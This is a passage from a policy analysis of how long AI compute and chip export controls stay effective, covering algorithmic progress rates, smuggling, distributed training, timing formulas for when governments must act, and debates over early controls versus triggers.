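years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts published estimates of r between 3 and 60. If a control holds the target to a hundredth of the compute it needs, the control lasts 4.2 years at r = 3 but only 1.1 years at r = 60. The estimate that CNAS cited, a halving every eight months, corresponds to an r of 2.8, so it is slightly more optimistic about controls than anything in Barnett's range.

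The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the FLOP required, because chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. With an r of 3, the cost of a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year, or about 15-fold in two years. Both trends weaken a control that works by making chips expensive, while only r weakens a cap on FLOP.

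These lifetimes overstate how much a control delays a developer, who would have needed some time to reach the capability even without it. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Suppose a developer has a hundredth of the compute it needs and its supply grows at that rate. At r = 3, it reaches the capability in 1.8 years. If a control freezes its supply, it takes 4.2 years, a delay of 2.4 years. The delay shrinks to nine months at r = 10 and to three and a half months at r = 60.

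A control that removes only part of a developer's compute gains less time. Losing half causes a delay of log(2)/log(r) years, which is 7.6 months at r = 3 and 3.6 months at r = 10. ChinaTalk estimates that the remote-access rule, if enforced, would add six months to the American lead, which is between those two figures. That estimate may be slightly high, since most Chinese developers would probably lose less than half their compute.

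### Why estimates of r differ

Some of the disagreement is about what r should measure. The low figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pretraining. The high figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training.

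MIRI's analysis also measures the speed of catching up, not of frontier progress. It estimates how much compute others need to match a capability after some model has first reached it, whereas forecasters of frontier progress want to know how much the leading models would improve if methods got better but compute stayed the same. Catching up is probably easier, because followers know that the capability is possible, may learn how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example of this last method, called distillation, in which the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the training compute.

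MIRI measured catch-up using scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it identified the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to see how quickly the minimum compute fell. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year. An average with weights chosen by judgement gives about 60-fold.

The lines range from a twofold fall a year to a 30,000-fold one, and several are based on only two models. Epoch AI illustrates the risk of such comparisons with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fall of more than 200 million-fold a year. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered,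 and suspected that two inefficient models were responsible. Rerunning the analysis without those two lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. Other problems remained, including developers who train their models to do well on benchmarks. But the critic still forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year, so the two sides disagreed less in practice than it seemed.

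The estimate depends nearly as much on the statistical method as on the choice of data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. Its main method gives 6, fitting the same kind of statistical model differently gives 20, and looking directly at record-setting AI models gives about 10. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses time horizons instead and estimates 3.5.

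| Estimate | What it covers | r | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Mostly model design and training methods | 2.2 | 5.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizons of two families of open models | 3.5 | 3.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6 | 2.6 years |
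| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 60 | 1.1 years |

Both organisations are quite uncertain about their estimates. Epoch AI's 80% range for its best guess runs from 2 to 50. MIRI expected 20 overall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

Another complication is that r may depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating such results, the study attributes 88% of the gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and to a better balance between a model's size and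 its training data.

If the study is right, compute controls should stay effective for longer. A developer limited to small runs would miss the methods that help only in large ones, and a developer short of compute for experiments would also discover fewer methods. But the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolated the results to 10^23. Epoch AI also observes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is probably the reason. Better data can help small developers too.

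The catch-up figures are usually the relevant ones for estimating how long a control will last, since the aim is to stop others from repeating what a frontier model has already done. An r between 10 and 20 seems a sensible central assumption for a target that can distil from leading models and read published research. For a target cut off from both, r might be closer to 3. Automated AI research would raise r. If it doubled the pace of progress, an r of 10 would become 100, and a hundredfold margin would last one year.

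A government can respond by lowering its threshold as the requirement falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) recommends that any rule with a compute threshold include a way to update it, and that the threshold be used to trigger closer examination of a model. But repeated updates would quickly extend a rule from a handful of companies to a great many. At r = 10, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^24 after two years. That is about a sixth of the compute used for Kimi K2.5, and 750 H100s could supply it in under six weeks.

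### More actors than a government can watch

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, treats the same decline as a problem of supply and demand. After a frontier model demonstrates a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor tries to acquire the capability when this cost is lower than what the capability is worth to it, so more actors seek it as the cost falls.

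A government will accept some of the actors who want access to the capability and will want to stop the rest. As more actors want access, the number it wants to stop grows, and someone has to watch, deter or block each of them. The control fails when this work costs more than the government can sustain, even if the rule is as strict as when it was introduced.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train this year and that the cost falls by 90% each year. One hostile group would pay $1 billion, five would pay $100 million, 40 would pay $10 million and 300 would pay $1 million. If the government can keep track of up to 50 groups, it copes until three years from now, when the cost reaches $1 million and 300 groups are trying.

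An export control that made training ten times as expensive would postpone that moment by one year, or by 2.1 years if the cost fell threefold a year instead of tenfold. The control would have no effect on a group that valued the model at $50 billion, or on one that would never pay more than $1,000. It changes the decisions of groups near the margin, as Sytsma points out, but the cost soon falls enough for them to train the model anyway.

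If the government could track 400 groups instead of 50, the controls would also stay effective for a year longer. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Having a few large cloud providers check their customers probably fits that description better than investigating each buyer separately.

Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. In the invented example, the regime fails if the cost keeps falling, many untrusted groups find the lower price worth paying, and enforcement can't keep up with their number. These conditions may not match Sytsma's exactly. The government has some influence over the price those groups face and how cheaply it can monitor them, but much less over the general fall in cost. The framework is deliberately simplified, so it explains why a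 control loses effectiveness but doesn't predict when.

Raising costs can even backfire. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between channels that a government can monitor and channels it cannot. It examines when a change in their relative cost moves users toward monitored channels, makes little difference, or drives them away. For example, strict identity checks at American cloud companies might persuade a suspicious customer to give up, or they might lead that customer and many harmless ones to run an open-weight model on their own machines, where nobody would see what they did.

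### Barnett's four groups of pathways

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, starts from a much stricter control than an export ban. States would forbid training above a compute threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that weakens the threshold, and verify one another's compliance. The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to do this, sorts them into four groups, and judges how reversible each would be.

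| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring | States lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Training threshold | | Training across many sites; failed limits on research | Algorithmic progress; new methods and heavier use of compute when models run |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can sustain itself |
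| Politics | AI companies' influence; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

Almost everything in the last column is information. Governments can replace a faulty monitoring device or change their minds about inspections, but they cannot take back a training method once it is widely known. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and MIRI has a stake in showing that delay is dangerous because it has published a proposed treaty along the same lines. The general pattern still seems right. The ratings for politics are harder to defend, since a company's influence over government could last longer than the time available to act.

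The effects of these pathways multiply. If smuggling doubles the compute a target can use, and linking several sites multiplies it by five, the target has ten times as much. Multiplying the target's compute by k shortens the control lifetime by log(k)/log(r) years, so a tenfold increase shortens it by one year at r = 10 and by 2.1 years at r = 3.

Barnett's priorities here differ from those that follow from Sytsma's framework. Barnett wants governments to slow the decline itself by restricting research, and thinks they would need to do so to restrain AI for more than a few months. Lowering r from 10 to 3 would extend the lifetime of a control with a hundredfold margin from 2.0 years to 4.2. However, the restrictions would be very hard to enforce. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, which would help inspectors, but those people could move to a country that refuses inspections, and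 AI systems may soon do much of their work.

### Running a dangerous model

Barnett's regime focuses on training because a single small cluster can run a finished model, so use is much harder to control than training. To stop people from using a dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor small clusters, either to detect forbidden work or to check that each ran only approved models.

Deleting the model would not solve this. Developers save many copies on many chips during ordinary training. The weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive. A developer might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

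The formula gives the date when the target could train the model itself, but a training control stops working immediately if the model is stolen or openly released. A forecaster should use whichever date comes first. Barnett concludes from this risk of sudden failure, and from the lack of any visible point of no return, that governments should act early.

The distinction could also blur, because it reflects how developers build models now. A model that kept learning while in use would not fit it well.

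### Smuggled, licensed and home-made chips

In the largest recent smuggling case to reach the courts, a co-founder of an American technology company faced charges in March 2026 of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, according to a CNN report that Barnett cites. At an assumed $40,000 for each H100-equivalent, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,500 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 46 days at 40% of full speed. So if the charge is true, one scheme could have supplied enough chips for a large training run, even though they would make up only about 2% of China's total compute on ChinaTalk's very rough estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

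Smuggled chips also stay useful for longer than their age suggests. An H100 falls further behind newer chips every year, but algorithmic progress increases what it can do. At r = 10, a hidden cluster with a tenth of the compute needed for a given dangerous run this year will have enough next year without adding chips. Smuggled chips have no paper trail, and location tracking on new chips does little to find them.

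Governments also permit some of the leakage by licensing chip sales. In May 2026 the United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited by Barnett. According to Lawfare, Beijing then discouraged its laboratories from buying the chip, even though it outperforms the domestic alternatives, to push demand toward Chinese manufacturers. Lawfare interprets this as a sign that China is not in an all-out race to artificial general intelligence. Discouraging purchases would also make sense if Beijing expected to lose access to foreign chips and was willing to accept weaker models for a while.

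Chinese chip production shortens the time a chip ban stays effective, because it lets the target's compute grow during the ban. If domestic chips raised a developer's compute by half each year, a hundredfold margin would last 3.1 years instead of 4.2 at r = 3, and 1.7 years instead of 2.0 at r = 10. The actual growth rate is hard to establish from outside. SMIC still lacks extreme-ultraviolet machines, and Epoch AI lists only three suppliers of fast memory, none of them Chinese. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature, and considers new production easier to track than chips already sold.

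Domestic chip production may matter little, however, to whether China can reach a single fixed capability. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, China's existing chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a day. Even if the true total is ten times smaller, they would need only about ten days. The chips are not all in one place and are also used for other work, but a ban on further supply cannot keep China below a compute threshold that its existing chips can reach. Domestic production has more effect on how far China trails the frontier and on how many copies of a model it can run.

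Some ways around compute controls don't involve acquiring chips. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells China access to the best American models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns that distillation lets a rival advance at lower cost and complicates export controls. In the formula, distillation raises r for the follower. Buying access weakens a control more than distillation does, because the buyer gets the capability without training anything, although the model's owner can still cut the buyer off.

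### Training spread over many sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange data constantly, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Distributed training lets chips at separate sites work independently for longer and share results less often, which makes ordinary internet connections more usable. If the method works well enough, a developer could train a dangerous model across several clusters that are each too small for compute controls to cover.

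Barnett cites research by both frontier companies and smaller groups on training models over slow connections. One smaller group trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet with participants who did not have to trust each other. The model has about a fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3, so it shows that the approach works, but not whether it could produce a frontier model. Frontier companies have commercial reasons to continue this research, because the same methods let them combine data centres in different regions. To stop it, a government would have to restrict work that is also commercially useful.

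Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could look for unusual traffic patterns, although Barnett accepts that a competent adversary might evade detection, and intelligence agencies could search for such operations directly. Lowering the size threshold is probably the most dependable of these options, but it subjects more universities and ordinary businesses to inspection.

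For now, distributed training looks like a smaller threat to controls than algorithmic progress. Even ten sites working together with no loss of efficiency would gain only as much as one year of algorithmic progress at r = 10. The two also reinforce each other, because a smaller training run needs fewer sites.

### More compute when models run

A cap on training doesn't limit what developers do with a model afterwards. Reasoning models improve their answers by working on a problem for longer, so extra compute during answering can partly replace extra training. According to an estimate that Epoch AI lists, early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times the compute. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, a larger token limit alone more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon. A regulator who judged that model by its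 training compute, or by tests with the smaller limit, would have underestimated it considerably.

This also makes r harder to interpret. If a newer model matches an older one with less training but needs much more compute for every answer, some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used to run the model. When the critic of MIRI's estimate raised this point, MIRI replied that running costs are so low for the tasks models do today that they would hardly matter if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous. The critic accepted this for present tasks but expected the costs to matter for harder ones.

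Barnett observes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time on very many chips, it may be dangerous only in large clusters that governments already monitor. More generally, controls that no longer limit who has a model may still limit how much harm those who have it can do. Lambert guesses that a model the size of Mythos Preview needs 100 H100s. At that rate, a hundred installations would need 10,000 chips, which would draw more than 12 megawatts before cooling and would be difficult to buy or rent unnoticed.

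This remaining protection will weaken too. The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run is growing even faster than the chips' raw speed, so an attacker with a fixed number of chips will be able to run more agents each year.

Of the four risks, the protection is probably strongest for automated AI research, where a rival needs compute for experiments as well as for running its AI researchers, and for military uses that require many systems to operate at once. It helps less against hacking. At the developers' advertised prices, 10,000 full-length attempts on AISI's simulated network would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most of the cheaper attempts would fail against a well-defended company, but a criminal could afford to make them.

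Limits on the quantity of compute offer almost no protection against someone who needs advice on making a pathogen, because a few long conversations use very little of it. For that kind of harm, Sytsma advises using the time gained from controls to secure the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. In biology these include synthetic DNA, laboratory materials and practical skill.

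## Calculating the latest date to act

The five estimates can now go into one calculation. Let F be the date on which a frontier model first has the dangerous capability, and D the diffusion lag. An open-weight model or a rival then has the capability at F + D. Let S be the date on which work on defences starts, and M the countermeasure lead time, so that the defences are in place at S + M. The time between these two dates is the unprotected gap:

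G = (S + M) − (F + D)

If G is zero or less, the defences arrive first and nobody needs a control on the capability's spread. If G is positive, a control must take effect by F + D and stay effective for at least G. With a control lead time of K, the latest start date is

F + D − K

In the power-grid example, F and S are month 0, D is 12 months, M is 30 and K is 18. These values give the same answers as before, a gap of 18 months and a start at month −6.

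Some capabilities are dangerous as soon as a single developer has them. The control then has to prevent the first training run, so D drops out and the latest start date is F − K. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes in this class AI that can do much of the work of AI development, because such a system could offset hardware restrictions by finding more efficient algorithms.

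Acting a month late can add far more than a month of exposure. If a developer publishes a model's weights the week before a control takes effect, the weights stay public and the exposure lasts for the whole of G.

### Hacking and biology

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| F | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | January 2028 (assumed) |
| D | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6 months (assumed) |
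| S | April 2026 (Project Glasswing) | January 2027 (assumed) |
| M | 2 years, for slow users (assumed) | 5 years (assumed) |
| K | 1 to 2 years (estimate for a chip ban) | 1 to 2 years (same estimate) |
| Capability spreads, F + D | October to November 2026 | July 2028 |
| Gap, G | 17 to 18 months | 42 months |
| Latest start, F + D − K | October 2024 to November 2025 | July 2026 to July 2027 |

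For hacking, a chip ban would have needed to start between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody had seen the capability by then, and in November 2025 AISI still thought the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling only every eight months. GLM-5.3 in fact matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits after about four months, which moves the window two to three months earlier.

The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, a year before that window opened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that such controls need longer to have their full effect, because a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship. On that estimate, the latest start was between October 2023 and November 2024, so the tightening was only just early enough. Even controls that start in time can fail if companies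 can get around them. GLM-5.3 still came out, after smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and policy changes in Washington had weakened the ban.

The gap also determines how strong the control must be. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, delaying a developer by G years requires dividing its compute by about r^G. An 18-month delay requires a 32-fold cut if r = 10 and a fivefold cut if r = 3. ChinaTalk estimates that the remote-access rule of November 2026 would gain six months if enforced, a third of the 18 months needed.

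The two-year figure for M is a guess based on how long Microsoft has kept extending support for Windows 10. For an organisation like Mozilla, three months would be closer. Its defences would then have been ready in July 2026, before the capability spread, and it would have needed no control.

The biology dates are much less certain. F, the day a model can guide a novice through the laboratory work, is set at January 2028, but no trend supports that date. The Boston trial did not find that ability in mid-2025. Five years is a guess at the time needed for DNA screening, surveillance and stockpiles together.

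A 42-month delay would require cutting the target's compute about 3,000-fold at r = 10, or 47-fold at r = 3. No chip ban so far has come close to a 3,000-fold cut. Starting the defences a year earlier shortens the gap by a year whatever r is. If governments wait for a test result in January 2028 before starting, the gap grows to 54 months. If masks and screening alone were enough and took two years, it would shrink to six months. In biology, then, the more urgent deadline is probably the one for starting on defences.

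### Automated AI research

For automated AI research the relevant date is F − K, and K is long for controls that need new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. It gives two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to make up most of the stock. Ansari's figures for tamper-resistant meters imply 5.5 to 8 years.

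The table assumes that F falls in the middle of 2027 (AI Futures Project), 2032 (the median result of Kwa's model) or 2040 (Ege Erdil). The forecasts are for slightly different milestones, but these differences are small compared with the 13 years between the earliest and latest dates.

| Control | K | F = 2027 | F = 2032 | F = 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosures on existing chips | 1 to 3 years | mid-2024 to mid-2026 | mid-2029 to mid-2031 | mid-2037 to mid-2039 |
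| New chips, shorter estimate | 2 to 5 years | mid-2022 to mid-2025 | mid-2027 to mid-2030 | mid-2035 to mid-2038 |
| New chips, longer estimate | 5.5 to 8 years | mid-2019 to early 2022 | mid-2024 to early 2027 | mid-2032 to early 2035 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, every deadline in its column has passed, and only a control with a lead time of a few months could still work, such as one that uses cloud companies' existing records. If Erdil is right, the earliest deadline is at least five years away. In the 2032 column, the deadline ranges from two years ago to 2031, depending on the hardware.

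A programme that is too late for 2027 may still be worth starting. Suppose a government gives the three dates probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and new chips take five years. A programme that begins in January 2027 finishes in January 2032 and has a 60% chance of being in time. If it begins a year later, the chance falls to 25%. The drop is this sharp only because the example has three possible dates, but each year of delay would still lower the chance under a smoother forecast.

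Delay also increases the number of chips without built-in controls, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Epoch AI's figures imply that 4 million is only about 8% of the stock at the end of 2026.

F may also be hard to recognise when it arrives, because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows how to measure whether an AI system could by itself set off catastrophically dangerous AI development. A government that plans to act at F − K is therefore basing its deadline on an event it might not recognise.

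### Using ranges

A single date doesn't show how much of the estimate is guesswork. In the forecast for a 160-hour hacking horizon, F lies between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029, D between 4 and 10 months, and K between 12 and 24 months. Combining the extremes puts the latest start anywhere from May 2025 to October 2029.

Moving F alone across its range shifts the latest date to act by 36 months, compared with 12 for K and 6 for D. If the errors are independent, F accounts for about 88% of the variance. Better forecasts of the frontier would therefore help far more than better estimates of the lag. Once a frontier model has the capability, F is known and K becomes the largest source of error. The required duration, G, also depends on M and S, and in biology M probably matters most.

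Using the middle of each range gives a latest start date of August 2027. A government that starts then has an even chance of being late, because half of the possible latest start dates are earlier. If each range covers the middle 80% of a bell curve, the combined 80% range extends about 19 months either side of August 2027. To cut the chance of being late to 25%, the government would need to have started by October 2026, and to cut it to 10%, by January 2026. Starting in early December 2026 leaves a chance of about 30%.

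These percentages are less precise than they look because the inputs are unlikely to be independent. For example, automated AI research could bring F forward and change D at the same time.

How much risk of lateness to accept depends on what each error costs. If a month too early costs E and a month too late costs L, total expected cost is lowest when the chance of being late is

E / (E + L)

The median is the right date only when acting a month late does as much harm as acting a month early. If acting late does three times as much harm, the government should accept a 25% chance of being late. If it does nine times as much, the government should accept a 10% chance. When most of the harm comes from being late at all, as with published weights, L is hard to express per month, but this is usually a reason to choose an earlier date.

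### The cost of starting too early

The harm from starting early also depends on F. In a 2025 brief, the International Center for Law & Economics describes the dispute over chip exports as mainly about timelines. It warns that if transformative AI is a decade or more away, controls could speed up China's technological independence, hurt American companies and perhaps make the situation around Taiwan more dangerous.

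Starting controls earlier still helps. If a developer's compute would otherwise grow about fourfold a year, freezing it a year sooner leaves the developer with a quarter as much and, at r = 10, delays a given capability by about seven months. The delay is shorter if the developer uses the extra year to find other suppliers.

Controls that slow AI everywhere also delay its benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the effect of delay on people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die each day. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by stopping ageing, then launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. When Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. A long delay isn't worthwhile if safety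 progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it.

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give 33%. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and including them could justify much longer delays. The argument also hardly applies to narrow controls, since keeping exploit-writing models off the internet for 18 months would not obviously postpone a cure for ageing.

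### Learning before regulating

Economists have studied a closely related problem, how fast to adopt a technology when its harm may be irreversible and society learns about it over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A sector should switch once

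this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss if it is stuck after a disaster)

Here μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck. In the example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so their product is 0.5% a year. With each year that passes without a disaster, μ falls, reaching about 8% after 20 years, and more sectors switch. Adoption should start slowly and then speed up.

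The model's most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should often spread more slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years with growth of 2.6% a year, and almost 60 with 3.8%. Because the damage grows along with the technology and the model discounts the future at 4%, a permanent loss is worth 71 times the first year's damage at the lower growth rate and 500 times at the higher one. This sensitivity to the growth rate makes the result rather fragile. With this discount rate, the model cannot handle growth of 4% or more because the sums become infinite. The result also reverses if the damage is small compared with the technology's output.

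Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too soon. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman show that where such a tax is impractical, a government can still improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a later date.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that society learns just by waiting. If harms show up only when people use the technology, society learns nothing about them by delaying. Suppose using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, society should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful and society can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%,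 with the second period's benefits discounted by a tenth.

Irreversibility weakens this argument. When society cannot stop, Gans finds that optimists should slow down, while moderate pessimists may still want a small trial. Gans also has in mind harms like misinformation and lost jobs, which a government can observe and respond to, whereas a pandemic would do great damage before a government could learn from it.

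A developer can withdraw a hosted model, so using it is a fairly low-risk way to learn about its harms. The case for waiting is stronger for open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn after release. Project Glasswing was a sensible compromise on either side of this disagreement, since defenders learned from using Mythos Preview while Anthropic could still switch it off.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It considers a regulator who knows less than the firm and does not know how the firm learns. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A firm that tolerates more risk than the public does will stay below the cap only when it sees a good reason for caution, and the public benefits from that caution too. Their earlier paper,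 *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar answer for risky research by combining a fixed tax with a hard limit on experiments.

The theory does not cover where to set the cap or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. That judgement is reasonable for a pause, but preparation in 2023 would not necessarily have been premature, because a hardware control with a lead time of 5.5 to 8 years would have been ready only between 2028 and 2031.

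### Rivals and response times

None of these models includes a rival that keeps advancing, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does. In its model, a follower starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier. By month 24 the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, which leaves the other side less time to notice and respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends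 the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A pause agreement therefore has a control lifetime of its own, which a planner should compare with G. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project is longer than any of these lifetimes.

The defence against dangerous automated research is largely safety research, and nobody knows how long that takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) looks for policies that meet two limits, a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of no more than 12 months. In the central scenario, meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months even with all compute devoted to safety, and 30 months are available. If safety research were half as productive, the minimum would be 34.4 months, and no policy could meet both limits. One policy that does meet them cuts the risk of catastrophe from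 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI over five years. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between policies is more informative than either percentage.

The adoption models also leave out K. In these models, regulators act as soon as they learn something, which makes waiting look safer than it is for any control as slow as a chip ban.

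## Choosing between early controls, triggers and defence alone

Nobody knows when a frontier model will first be dangerous enough to justify strict compute controls, and most people who write about such controls admit this. They disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Some want governments to start building the means of control now. Others want governments to agree on a trigger condition and impose controls when it is met. A third group would mostly leave compute alone and use the time to strengthen defences.

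These positions are closer than they sound. Even Barnett, who describes the strictest eventual regime, recommends only preparations for now, and the leading advocates of defence accept some limits on chips.

### Building the controls early

Barnett argues for preparing early because nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A government that waits for a clear sign may therefore pass a point of no return before it realises. Preparation is a small burden by comparison, and a government can stop if it proves unnecessary.

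Most of the preparations concern chips. Governments would locate existing stockpiles and require each new chip to verify its location before it will run. The owner could not switch this mechanism off, because a chip that stops reporting its location might be running anywhere. Small buyers would rent computing power from large cloud providers instead of owning chips, and countries would get chip-making equipment only if they seemed likely to accept inspections later. Barnett also wants AI companies to report their models' capabilities, and suggests resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

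The argument is convincing for measures that take a long time to build and cost little to abandon. It does little to show how early to act, because an invisible point of no return would have justified the same steps in 2016. Deciding when to act still requires estimates of when the danger will arrive and how long controls take to put in place. The argument also does not justify a cap on training today, because a cap would cost money from the first day.

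The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, puts the cost of American chip controls to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not show the calculation. China retaliated by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earths. According to the essay, the controls also pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China. Most of this harm comes from refusing to sell chips, and a register of where chips are would cause far less of it. But Barnett's list also includes tougher export enforcement and limits on equipment, so the objection still partly applies to it.

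The evidence on Chinese self-reliance is mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that equipment controls have left the United States and its suppliers producing 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. China's progress toward self-reliance has therefore been slow so far. A chip ban gives Huawei more customers, but an equipment ban limits what Huawei can make for them. Banning chips early and equipment later could therefore give Huawei new customers while it can still get the equipment to supply them. IFP notes that China can still buy many of the deep-ultraviolet machines used to make AI chips.

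The objection about state power is harder to answer with figures. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take control of frontier AI regardless of advice, because security officials will not settle for a company's assurance that misuse is unlikely. That control could become permanent, because a state with the best AI can use it to monitor who gets chips and models. Leicht would divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

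A chip register would add to a government's power, but a government can do harm without one. In June 2026, a single government letter made Anthropic switch off two models. With better information and narrower legal powers, officials might have asked for less.

### Waiting for a trigger

A trigger is meant to avoid imposing a control before it is needed. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that rules written too early may be badly designed and obstruct progress, while rules written too late leave people exposed to the risks. Mature research on those risks could take decades. Karnofsky therefore defends "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to adopt a particular safeguard if its model reaches a particular capability, and revises the promise as it learns more. Anthropic's biological thresholds are an example.

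IFP's report of August 2026 applies the idea to automated AI research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop tools to "pace" such research. IFP found the word too vague to act on and proposed a definition. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, making models safer or making society more resilient.

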